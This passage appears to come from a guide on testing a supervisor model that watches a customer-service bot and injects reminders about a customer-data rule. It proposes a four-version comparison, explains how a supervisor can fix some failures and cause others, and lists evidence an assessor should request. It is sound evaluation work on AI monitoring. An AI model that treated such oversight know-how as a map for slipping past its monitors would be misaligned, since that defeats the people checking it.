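The most important comparison is with the simplest alternative, a bot that has the same guidance in its own prompt from the start. If the supervised bot is instead compared with one that has never received the customer-data rule, the test can't separate the supervisor's effect from the effect of the rule itself. Neither Qiu and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues report results for a bot with the guidance in its prompt, so their results can't show that a second model was necessary.

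A builder should run every planted case through four versions:

| Version | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Bot without the rule | Shows how common the problem is |
| Rule in the opening prompt | Tests the simplest remedy |
| Rule repeated before every reply | Tests whether a fixed reminder is enough |
| Rule in the opening prompt, plus the supervisor | Shows what the supervisor adds |

The third version matters because an injected instruction also works as a reminder close to the newest message. If a fixed reminder works just as well, the company can avoid paying for the supervisor.

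Using the same cases for each version also reveals new failures that can't be identified from the totals. If the bot with the rule in its prompt fails in 50 of 500 cases and the supervised bot fails in 20, the supervisor may have corrected 35 failures and caused five new ones. Those five are worth reading first, because an instruction may have confused the bot.

### What an assessor should ask to see

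- the written rule, with the labelled cases and those on which people disagreed
- the number of cases at each link, as counts and not only percentages
- needless interventions per 1,000 messages from a silent run on live chats
- the results for the same bot with the rule in its own prompt
- the number of separate chats or scenarios behind each rate
- proof that the final test cases played no part in writing the prompts
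- the model judge's agreement with people on the company's own cases
- the date of the last full test, and every change to the models or prompts since then
- the full log of several failures, including at least one that the supervisor caused
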